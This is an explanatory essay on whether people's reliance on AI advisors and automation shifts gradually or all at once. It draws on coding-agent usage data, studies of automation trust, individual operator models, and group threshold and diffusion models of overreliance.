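# Whether reliance on AI advisors shifts gradually or flips all at once

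## What it means for reliance to shift gradually or all at once

People and institutions take a growing share of their advice from machines, such as recommended drug doses, trading signals, computer code and answers to everyday questions. Relying on such a machine means acting on its output. Reliance can grow through many intermediate levels, which is a graded change, or go from little to near-complete with few or no levels in between, which is a step change. Findings from psychologists, engineers and economists can seem to conflict, partly because some studies follow single decisions and others follow a whole profession.

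Software development produced an example of each kind of shift within a few months. One involved Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on a user's behalf. By default it asks the user to approve every action, but the user can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, called the shift gradual and said it suggested "a steady accumulation of trust".

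Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, changed much faster. In October 2025 he said AI agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and in December those proportions reversed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later quoted him as saying that programming had changed "not gradually" but "specifically this last December".

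Karpathy's figures are rough estimates, and he may well have passed through 40% and 60% in the weeks between. The tools had also changed. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. It quotes Willison on models that get slightly better until they cross "an invisible capability line". On that account, gradual improvement in the models led to an abrupt change in how people used them.

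### Reliance, trust, adoption and calibration

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and trust leads to it only indirectly. A person's beliefs about the machine shape their trust, which combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine to form an intention to rely on it. Even then, a lack of time or an error in setting up the machine can keep the person from acting on that intention. Adoption means having a system and using it at all, whether or not anyone follows its advice.

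Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a hospital installs a program that recommends drug doses, and every doctor sees its recommendations from the first day. Adoption is complete at once, but the doctors go on prescribing as before, so reliance stays near zero. Over some months the recommendations turn out well and the doctors come to trust them, but they are busy and used to their habits, so their prescribing hardly changes. Then the hospital requires a written reason for every departure from the recommended dose. Reliance jumps within a week, though the doctors trust the program no more than before. Karpathy's case shows a similar gap between reliance and trust. Even as he handed most of his coding to agents, he warned that anyone with code that matters should "watch them like a hawk".

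Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's ability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Calibrated reliance applies this idea to behaviour. A person follows the machine where it is more likely to be right, and checks or overrides it where it is not. Overreliance means accepting wrong output that a check could have caught.

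Two people can rely on an advisor equally often and differ in how well calibrated their reliance is. Suppose the dose program is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a check would expose all ten errors. Dr Adams accepts the 90 correct doses and rejects the ten wrong ones. Dr Brown also accepts 90 doses, but these include all ten wrong ones, and she rejects ten correct ones. Both doctors have a reliance of 90%, but only Adams is perfectly calibrated.

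Calibration does not always improve with experience, either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people held repeated conversations with an advisor. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when the experimenters told them the true answers. Without that feedback, an AI model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People's reliance on an advisor can therefore stay the same even when its advice has become worse.

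The literature also uses three older terms, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which they link to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation, which commonly follows false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so one management decision can shift many people's behaviour at once.

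### Four levels at which reliance can shift

Lee and See described reliance as either engaging or disengaging the machine, but added that this was a simplification and that reliance is "often a more graded process". Which description fits depends on the level of analysis.

| Level | What to measure | Step change | Graded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | How far a person moves from a first judgement towards the advice | The person either ignores the advice or adopts it whole | The person moves part of the way |
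| One person | The share of that person's decisions that follow the machine, over time | The share goes from hardly any to nearly all within days | The share climbs over months |
| One organisation | The share of its work that rests on machine output | A new rule or default moves every team together | Teams change one after another |
| A sector | The same share across all its organisations | Most organisations change within one season | Organisations change over many years |

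In a single decision, reliance can be partial only if the task allows it. A doctor who can only accept or reject a dose will always appear to rely on the advice completely or not at all. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway towards the advice. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice, which is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it. Even when people can move partway, they often do not move. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged images and received an AI recommendation of "Over 21" or "Under 21". Their average updating was close to zero when the recommendation confirmed a sufficiently strong prior belief, and larger when it contradicted the prior.

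Even one person's reliance is a sum over many kinds of task. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the programmer addyo suggests that a reversal like Karpathy's may apply more to new or personal projects than to existing software. A programmer could hand all new projects to AI in December and all existing ones in June, and the yearly record would show a moderate rise with a pause in the middle.

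Public evidence about an organisation often shows only how much it relies on AI now, rather than how it got there. addyo quotes the creator of Claude Code as saying that the agent, with Opus 4.5, writes "pretty much 100% of our code". That is near-complete reliance, but the quote doesn't show whether the team reached it through a single decision or one engineer at a time. Sector figures tend to describe adoption. A later study by Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Such activity shows that someone on the project uses an agent, but gives little indication of how closely anyone checks its work.

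Feedback can make reliance shift abruptly in both individuals and groups. Lee and See describe operators of automated processes who ended up using either fully automatic or fully manual control. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulates groups that suddenly become overreliant when members see one another using AI without checking its output.

### The averaging problem

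A smooth curve for a group does not show that its members changed smoothly. Take 100 users of an AI advisor, each of whom ignores it completely until some day and follows it completely from then on. On any given day, the group's average reliance is simply the percentage of users who have already switched:

R(t) = (number of users whose switching day is t or earlier) / 100

The distribution of switching days determines the shape of the average reliance curve. If exactly one user switches each day, the average rises in a straight line. If a few users switch early, most switch around the middle and a few switch late, it rises in an S-shaped curve. For example, if switching days follow a bell curve centred on day 100 with a standard deviation of 20 days, average reliance is about 2% on day 60, 16% on day 80, 50% on day 100, 84% on day 120 and 98% on day 140. The average never rises by more than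 about two percentage points a day, even though each user goes straight from 0% to 100%.

The group average would be identical for another 100 users who each raised their own reliance day by day along that same S-shaped curve. On day 80, 16 people in the first group follow the AI in everything and 84 ignore it, while all 100 people in the second group follow it about one time in six.

Psychologists studying learning found that a group average can hide how individuals change. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the warning to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that getting valid information about behaviour requires studying "the actual individual as an individual". Estes took up the problem in the 1950s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises his argument: an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot settle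 the form of individual learning. The same article applies this to people learning to sort objects by a rule. Each person may discover the rule suddenly but at a different time, so the average mixes people who have the rule with people who don't.

In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined records from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard conditioning tasks. They concluded that the familiar smooth learning curve was an artefact of averaging across animals. Individual animals typically showed an abrupt, often step-like rise from the untrained level of responding to the trained one.

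That finding does not hold everywhere. The psychologist Justin Harris followed Gallistel and colleagues' suggestion and fitted a curve to each rat's trial-by-trial responses in a task where a signal announced food. Responding often began late but then rose relatively gradually. Harris also found that a model in which learning grows steadily, but doesn't affect behaviour until it passes a threshold, fitted each rat's record equally well, so a late change in behaviour is compatible with slow learning beforehand. In *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, a small study of novice climbers, four learners improved continuously, two or possibly three improved suddenly, and one did not improve. The animal work shows that averages cannot reveal the individual pattern, which may be gradual or sudden.

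The same thing happens in data on AI advice. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions with AI help. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. The reanalysis compared each change in reported belief with the change recommended by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The overall slope was 0.494, as if everyone moved about half as far as the rule recommends. But 67.3% of the changes were exactly zero, and the slope among the rest was 0.949. The apparent caution therefore came partly from averaging reports that didn't move with reports that moved nearly the full amount. The researchers warn that rounding could also produce zeros, since a person whose belief shifts by two points may leave the slider alone. The data also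 measure beliefs about the AI, which may not match how much people rely on it.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's auto-approval curve. Suppose 20 of every 100 users turn on auto-approval from the start and leave it on, and another 20 do so at some later point. The pooled share climbs from 20% to 40%, although no individual changed gradually. Anthropic also smoothed the curve statistically, which would round off a jump. In addition, the people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. If they were more willing to auto-approve from the beginning, the curve could rise without any individual changing.

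### Telling a step from a slope

The most useful evidence is a dated history of each person's decisions. A researcher can align these histories by the day each person changed, rather than by calendar date, and then average them. This keeps sudden shifts visible, whereas ordinary averaging makes them look gradual. Because anyone who searches a noisy record for its biggest jump will find one, the researcher must also try the procedure on simulated users who change gradually.

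Intermediate reliance in individual users is a simpler clue. On day 100 of the example above, average reliance is 50% in both populations. If each user makes only one yes-or-no decision that day, both populations yield about fifty acceptances and fifty rejections, so they are indistinguishable. If each user makes ten decisions, users who switch outright accept either none or all ten, while only about one in 500 users who accept half the time would do so by chance. The decisions need to be similar, because a person who always follows the machine on easy cases and never on hard ones will also show intermediate reliance.

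A change-point test formally compares a sudden shift with a gradual one. The analyst fits one model with a constant level before some date and a different constant level after it, fits another with a steady slope or an S-shaped curve, and checks which explains the record better after a penalty for extra complexity. The test is unreliable on short records. Biswas and colleagues had ten trials per person per task and 18 candidate models, so they simulated data from known models to see whether their method would pick the right one. It recovered a model with an updating threshold 48% of the time, and several others only 4 to 16% of the time.

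Reversing the conditions tests whether the new level of reliance sustains itself. Suppose doctors begin to follow the dose program when its accuracy climbs past 90%. If they stop when accuracy falls below 90%, they are applying a threshold, and the change is sudden but fully reversible. If they keep following it until accuracy drops to 70%, the change shows hysteresis, meaning that the condition that restores the old state differs from the one that ended it. A gradual change can also fail to reverse, for instance because doctors are out of practice at working out doses themselves, so hysteresis alone does not prove that the change was sudden.

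Each test can mislead, so it is better to use several together. Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003) did this for changes of opinion in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*. They looked for "catastrophe flags", named after catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in a cause can produce sudden jumps. The flags include the jump itself, two clusters of values with a gap between them, and hysteresis.

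### What the pattern means for oversight

Oversight is a human's ability to notice that a machine is wrong and to stop or correct it in time. Greater reliance doesn't have to reduce oversight. In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupted Claude Code in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The difference may reflect closer monitoring or harder tasks.

The pattern of change affects how much warning a supervisor gets. A slow drift leaves time to act, but a supervisor who compares each month only with the one before may never respond, because no single month looks alarming. A sudden switch is easy to see afterwards, but the records before it may look normal, and a quarterly review could find that staff stopped checking ten weeks ago. Averages can also hide how reliance is spread among staff. If a hospital finds that its doctors accept 20% of recommended doses without checking,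 every doctor may be skipping one check in five, or one doctor in five may have stopped checking altogether. Reminders to all staff might help in the first case. In the second, some patients have no human check on their doses at all, and the hospital can identify them only by looking at each doctor's record.

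## Models of one user: how steady trust can produce sudden switches

A person's reliance on a machine can jump suddenly even when the machine's performance and the person's trust in it both rise steadily. Formal models of a single user, which express beliefs and choices as equations, show how this happens and when reliance should rise gradually instead.

### When a rational user would switch

How a user should respond to an improving AI depends on what they can do with its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a user who must pick either their own answer or the AI's. It defines reliance as the probability that the user picks the AI's answer when the two differ. Cases where the answers match don't count, because it is impossible to tell which one the user picked.

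Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. She knows how accurate the AI is overall, but can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. If the AI is right 78% of the time, she scores 80% by ignoring it, 79% by following it in a random half of their disagreements and 78% by always following it. If the AI improves to 82%, the same three policies score 80%, 81% and 82%. Following the AI in only some disagreements never scores higher than the better of always following it and always ignoring it, so her best level of reliance jumps from 0% to 100% when the AI's accuracy passes 80%.

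A doctor who switches a little late loses little accuracy. If she still ignores the AI at 82%, she loses two percentage points, although her reliance is as far from the ideal as it can be. Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes in reliance by how much they reduce the payoff.

If the doctor can recognise different kinds of question, she should decide separately for each kind whether to follow the AI. Suppose there are ten kinds, and she is right 80% of the time on all of them. The AI is right 79% of the time on its best kind, 77% on the next and so on down to 61%, and each upgrade adds two points on every kind. The first upgrade lifts the AI above 80% on its best kind, the second does the same for the next kind, and after ten upgrades she follows the AI on everything. Her reliance flips all at once within each kind, but the share of kinds on which she follows the AI rises by ten percentage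 points with each upgrade.

A user who estimates a number can also blend the two estimates. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate blend gives the machine this weight:

weight on the machine = (user's error)² / [(user's error)² + (machine's error)²]

Here "error" means the standard deviation, the typical distance from the truth. For a user whose error is 10:

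| Machine's error | Best choice if the user must pick one | Best weight on the machine if the user can blend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Own estimate | 0.20 |
| 15 | Own estimate | 0.31 |
| 10 | Either | 0.50 |
| 8 | Machine's estimate | 0.61 |
| 5 | Machine's estimate | 0.80 |

The change is steeper if the user and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight rises from 0 to 1 over the range in the table. Experiments on single pieces of advice show that real people often don't blend in this way.

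Checking also allows partial reliance. Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to review a piece of AI-written code, and the review exposes any error. An error she misses would take between 0 and 1,000 minutes to repair, with all values equally common, and she knows the repair time for each piece in advance. A review is worth her time when the chance of an error multiplied by the repair time exceeds five minutes. If 5% of the pieces contain an error, she should review those where an error would take more than 100 minutes to repair and accept the other 10% unread. At an error rate of 2% she should accept 25% unread, at 1% half, and at 0.5% everything. Her reliance changes gradually only because the repair times vary. If they were all the same, she would review every piece until the error rate fell below a certain value, and then none.

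### Gao and Lee's model of an operator

The doctor in the first example switches as soon as the AI becomes more accurate than she is. People who run machinery tend to respond later, and their response depends on what they were doing before. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled an operator who can leave a plant under automatic control or run it by hand. They adapted decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up over time until it crosses a threshold and triggers a choice. Their model repeats five steps:

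1. The operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is, and another about their own manual control. While a capability is visible, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth. While it is hidden, the belief drifts back towards its initial value.
2. Trust moves towards the belief about the automation: new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief.
3. Self-confidence moves towards the belief about manual control in the same way.
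4. Preference is trust minus self-confidence.
5. An operator in manual control switches to automatic when preference rises above a threshold θ. An operator in automatic control switches to manual when preference falls below −θ. Between the two, the operator carries on as before.

The number s sets the inertia. When s is 1, trust equals the current belief, and when s is close to 0, trust hardly moves. Gao and Lee used 0.5, so half of the old trust carries over at each step. They also added random noise to trust and self-confidence. Researchers still use the comparison in step 4. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tests whether this comparison predicts when people delegate to an AI over a series of trials.

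This example shows how the model produces a jump. An operator starts in manual control with a preference of −0.4, and the automation's true advantage over manual control is +0.4. There is no noise and the operator can see both capabilities clearly, so each new preference is half the old preference plus half the true advantage. The threshold is 0.27, the value Gao and Lee used. After the third step, the automation deteriorates and its advantage falls to −0.2.

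| Step | True advantage of automation | Preference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.4 | −0.40 | Manual |
| 1 | +0.4 | 0.00 | Manual |
| 2 | +0.4 | 0.20 | Manual |
| 3 | +0.4 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.05 | Automatic |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.08 | Automatic |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.14 | Automatic |
| Much later | −0.2 | −0.20 | Automatic |

The operator's preference for relying on the AI rises by 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. The first two rises don't change what the operator does, but the third, the smallest, takes reliance from 0% to 100%. A supervisor who watched only the controls would not see preference rising before the switch.

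The second half of the table shows hysteresis. Preference settles at −0.2, which is above −0.27, so the operator never goes back to manual control even though it is now better. Another operator who had used manual control throughout would also settle at −0.2 and stay with it. The two have the same machine, trust and self-confidence, and differ in reliance only because of their histories. This can happen whenever the true advantage lies between −0.27 and +0.27.

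Realistic noise weakens this result considerably, because an operator's history then delays the switch back to manual control but doesn't prevent it. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise in preference, so that standard deviation is about 0.14 per step. A preference that fluctuates this much around −0.2 would be below the −0.27 threshold about a third of the time, so the operator would soon return to manual. If the automation and manual control were equally good, preference would fall that low only about 5% of the time, and the return could take much longer.

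### The evidence from simulated plants

Gao and Lee fitted the model to data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. They completed 38 four-minute trials over three days, trying to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Each trial began in automatic control, and participants could switch to manual or back at any time. The second and third days each began with six trials without faults. In the next ten, either automatic or manual control had faults, which grew as the trials went on. Some participants heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise.

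Participants mostly spent either nearly 0% or nearly 100% of each trial in automatic control. As faults in the automation grew, more participants moved to manual control. The group's reliance therefore changed gradually, even though most people used one mode for nearly all of a trial. The published data show the share of participants at each level of reliance in each trial but don't track individuals across trials. Someone who switched once and someone who kept switching between trials would both appear at the extremes. The results are strong evidence of all-or-nothing use within a four-minute trial, but much weaker evidence of a single lasting switch.

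The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance across the four experimental conditions. Gao and Lee also plotted the simulated operators' use of automation against trust minus self-confidence, and the points followed an S-shaped logistic curve with a slope of 5.13. The probability of using the automation is about 11% when self-confidence exceeds trust by 0.5, 61% when they are equal and 95% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5. The curve is smooth because it pools many simulated operators and moments. Its slope describes the model's output and is not a separate measurement of real people.

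Changing one parameter at a time shows which parts of the model the data support. In the condition with the 79% fit, setting the threshold to zero cut the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching modes within a trial. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the fit to 4%, because the simulated operators never left their first choice. But removing the inertia by setting s to 1 still gave a fit of 77%. The data therefore support including something in the model that holds people in their current mode, but provide little evidence about how slowly trust changes.

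A threshold on preference is not the only possible explanation. Taking over a plant with time lags is a nuisance, and participants may have decided just once per trial. Gao and Lee chose their parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They acknowledged that a good fit is not a sufficient test and called for data from a wider range of tasks.

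Better evidence for inertia comes from earlier experiments that asked operators about their trust directly. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the first, even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, a model combining ratings of trust and self-confidence with a bias for each operator accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third replicated this with different faults and found that the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Some of the model's success may therefore reflect stable differences between people rather than changes in any one person's trust.

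The earlier work also found the all-or-nothing pattern. According to Gao and Lee, its operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial, and a logistic curve described the link between trust, self-confidence and use better than a straight line did. So trust changed gradually over several trials while use tended towards the extremes, and Gao and Lee's model reproduces this combination.

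### Why reliance can be slow to recover

Operators can watch some machines without relying on them. An air traffic controller, for example, can see the radar display even when not relying on it. Operators can judge other machines, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter, only by using them. Gao and Lee simulated both types and found no difference until the automation recovered from a fault. After that, operators who could see how well it was working while they worked by hand returned to it sooner.

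Suppose a fault has reduced both belief and trust to 0.2, and the operator has taken over with a self-confidence of 0.5. Engineers then repair the automation, raising its true capability to 1.0. If the operator can see this, and belief closes half the remaining gap at each step, belief rises to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, while trust rises more slowly to 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. At the fourth step, trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.27, so the operator switches back.

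Now suppose the operator can see the automation's quality only while using it. While the operator works by hand, belief drifts towards its initial value, say 0.7. At the drift rate Gao and Lee used in fitting their data, it covers 2% of the remaining distance per step, so it takes about 35 steps to get halfway. Trust can't rise above 0.7, which is only 0.2 above self-confidence, so without noise the operator never tries the repaired automation. Other models also let people observe the automation only when they use it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a trial has no robot outcome when the human makes the delivery by hand, so the human can't learn from it whether the robot has improved.

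Gao and Lee suggested this difference as one possible reason why some experiments had conflicting results. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that trust did not fully recover after an automatic pump controller became more reliable, whereas participants in other studies went back to repaired automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways.

The same thing can keep people in automatic control. Gao and Lee assumed that people can observe their manual skill only while working manually, and in the data, self-confidence rose markedly when participants took over during automation faults. A person who always leaves the work to the machine gets no such evidence of their own skill. With AI advisors, the product's design affects what evidence users get. A program that displays its recommended dose beside the doctor's own order lets her judge its advice even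 when she doesn't follow it, provided she later learns which dose was right. But a programmer who has stopped using a coding agent learns nothing about its latest version until she tries it again.

### Continuous or discrete: the later models

Later researchers disagree about whether trust and reliance can take intermediate values. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) sort earlier models by this question in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Some models treat both as continuous, but their continuous reliance comes from averaging on-off choices over many users or over time. A graded curve from such a model may therefore reflect the averaging described in the previous section. Other models treat both as discrete. Jeevanandam and Jain's own model, like Gao and Lee's, has continuous trust and on-off reliance.

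Sixteen people tested the model in a driving simulator. The car could drive itself without error for the whole route, though the participants didn't know this, and construction zones made some stretches harder. In the model, each driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload follow separate linear equations, and each has a personal threshold. The driver uses the automation when trust is above its threshold, when perceived risk is below its threshold, or when workload is above its threshold. The thresholds are the same for starting to use the automation and for stopping. Reliance can therefore switch suddenly, but it reverses as soon as the driver's state returns to the same point. Inertia delays the reversal but never prevents it, so the switches happen without lasting hysteresis.

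The model matched more than 80% of the on-off record for 13 of the 16 drivers. But for three of those 13, the fitted model never crossed a threshold, so its accuracy for them is not evidence about switching. Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted the model to the first half of each drive for seven drivers whom it had described well, and predicted the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them and fell to 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. For one driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half. Predicting new data is a harder test than fitting, and the mixed results suggest that fixed personal thresholds describe only some people.

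In hidden Markov models, trust itself jumps between a few distinct states. Researchers can't observe these states directly, so they infer them from the person's choices and estimate the chance of moving from one state to another. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used two states, low and high trust, for people supervising a robot that collected objects from shelves. The supervisors could step in if they expected the robot to fail.

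A model with only two trust states can still produce a smooth curve, because its estimate is a probability. Suppose a person with low trust has a 20% chance of moving to high trust at each step, and a person with high trust has a 90% chance of staying there. If the person is known to start with low trust, the estimated chance of high trust is 20% after one step, 34% after two and 44% after three. Mangalindan and colleagues found that estimates of this kind, based on behaviour alone, corresponded to the trust that participants reported. That supports interpreting the hidden state as trust, but it doesn't show that each person's trust had only two levels.

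*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) compared discrete and continuous trust more directly. In the study, 245 people judged whether someone's income was above $50,000, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of each person's 20 tasks. Participants learned after every task whether their decision had been correct. Li and colleagues tried two to six trust states, and three described the data best. Their model predicted individual choices better than either a model in which users weigh costs and benefits or one in which trust is continuous. For the group as a whole, the continuous model was sometimes just as good.

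The comparison still does not settle whether trust moves in jumps. The hidden-state model let the task and the latest feedback change trust more flexibly than the continuous model's fixed formula did, which may explain part of the hidden-state model's advantage. Each trust state also set only a probability of accepting the advice, so a user could change state without switching from ignoring the AI to following it. Participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the AI's, so some recommendations they "accepted" were probably answers they would have given anyway. Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance would exclude those cases.

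Trust is also hard to infer from behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that it was difficult to identify moments of low and high trust by applying simple rules to a user's past interactions. A hidden state that predicts choices well may usefully summarise recent behaviour without being an attitude the person holds.

Reversing the conditions, as in the earlier example of the dose program, could separate these accounts. The experimenter would have to wait at each level until the user's behaviour settles, because inertia alone makes people respond late, which can look like hysteresis. In Gao and Lee's model without noise, a user would start using the automation when its advantage reaches +0.27 and stop when it falls to −0.27. The experiments behind these models did not reverse conditions in this way. The AI in Li and colleagues' study was equally accurate throughout, and Jeevanandam and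 Jain's car never failed. The faults in the pasteurisation plant grew trial by trial, but the next day began with none. The operators' records show abrupt switches, but the hysteresis is so far only a prediction of the model.

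## Models of groups: when reliance tips and when it only drifts

The operators in Gao and Lee's model respond only to a machine. People who work together also respond to one another, and this influence can spread a small change through a whole group. Sociologists and economists have modelled this process for decades, mostly to study riots, fashions and new products.

### A chain of thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

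If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The crowd is almost identical, but it now produces one rioter instead of 100.

The same could happen in an office where 100 analysts can see whether their colleagues check AI-written reports. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", yet an auditor who found 100 analysts skipping the check in one office and only one in another would probably conclude that the first office had more careless staff.

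A chain with exactly one person at each threshold is fragile, but real people don't always join exactly at their threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who sometimes act before their threshold or fail to act after it. In groups of 100, thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone usually acted early where the group would otherwise have stalled. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, so one person's threshold is most likely to decide the outcome in a small group.

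### Growth without a tipping point

A behaviour can also spread from person to person without any tipping point. The standard example is the Bass model of new products, which Frank Bass tested on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain in *The Bass Model*, the rate at which people who have not yet adopted the product do so is:

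rate of adoption = p + q × (share of the group that has already adopted)

Here p is the influence from outside the group, such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. One of their examples uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. With time measured in years, 12% of the group has adopted after one year, 26% after two, 42% after three, 57% after four and 97% after ten. Growth speeds up as there are more adopters to imitate, then slows as fewer people are left to adopt. When p is 0 and a few people have already adopted, the result is the logistic curve, a symmetrical S.

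Halving p in this example moves the halfway point from about three and a half years to about five, but everyone still adopts in the end. Unlike a small change in Granovetter's crowd, a small change in the Bass model affects only when people join, not how many do. Nobody in the Bass model ever gives the product up, so it can't represent people who stop checking an AI's output and later start again.

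An S-shaped curve therefore doesn't show that a group has passed a tipping point. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, plotted two very similar curves, only one of which could come from simple contagion. He proved that adoption through Bass-type contagion can't accelerate once half the group has adopted, however much its members differ, whereas adoption in threshold models can. Acceleration past the halfway point is thus a clue that adoption depends on thresholds, though an improvement in the product partway through could also cause it.

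### The condition for two stable states

Biswas applies a condition for tipping to AI advice, taking it from a 2001 model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf. Each person either accepts the AI's output without checking it, which Biswas calls unverified use, or is careful. The group settles where

u = σ(θ(su − c))

- u is the share of people who accept the output unchecked.
- s is the strength of social proof, meaning how much more attractive unverified use is when everyone else does it than when nobody does.
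- c is the advantage of care, meaning how much better it seems to be careful when nobody else is skipping the check.
- θ is decisiveness. At 0 people choose at random, and at very high values they always take the option that seems better.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns the comparison into a probability between 0 and 1.

The share u appears on both sides because people's choices depend on what others do and also add up to what others see.

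Two stable states are possible only if θs is greater than 4, because the logistic curve's steepest slope is 1/4. If unverified use rises by one percentage point, people's reactions add at most θs/4 points in the next round. When θs is 3, the first point adds up to 0.75 of a point, which adds up to 0.56, and so on. The total, including the first point, can't exceed four points, so imitation magnifies the change but only to a limited extent. When θs is 6, one point can add 1.5 points, which can add 2.25, and the rise continues until nearly everyone has moved.

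The advantage of care must also lie in a middle range. If c is very large, nearly everyone checks whatever their colleagues do, and if it is very small, hardly anyone does. The limits of the range are the values of c at which one of the two stable states disappears. They occur at these levels of unverified use:

u = ½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4/(θs)))

With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and the two levels are 21% and 79%. Substituting these levels into c = su − (1/θ) × ln(u/(1 − u)) gives a range for c of about 0.26 to 0.34. The table shows where unverified use settles for several values of c.

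| Advantage of care (c) | If nearly everyone checks at first | If hardly anyone checks at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 88% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.27 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

At c = 0.30, the tipping point is 50% unverified use. A group that starts at 40% moves to 35%, 29% and 23% in the next three rounds and settles near 7%. A group that starts at 60% moves to 65%, 71% and 77% and settles near 93%.

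Suppose a team starts at c = 0.35 and checking slowly becomes more of a burden. Unverified use rises gradually from 4% to 21% as c falls to 0.26, then jumps to about 96%. If checking becomes easier again and c returns to 0.30, unverified use falls only to 93%. The team doesn't go back to checking until c passes 0.34, so the group shows hysteresis even if no individual member does.

### Why Biswas's simulated group did not flip

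Biswas also simulated a less uniform group of 400 people over 100 rounds. In each round, a person could solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. People differed in ability and in how well they checked answers, tasks differed in difficulty, and everyone learned from experience how good the AI was. Biswas then varied the strength of social proof from 0 to 0.6.

Verification fell smoothly from 29% of choices to 0.2%, although Biswas writes in the abstract that social proof "tips the population into collective overreliance". Groups that began with low trust in the AI ended in the same state as groups that began with high trust, so there was no hysteresis. This held even at θ = 30, where θs reaches 18.

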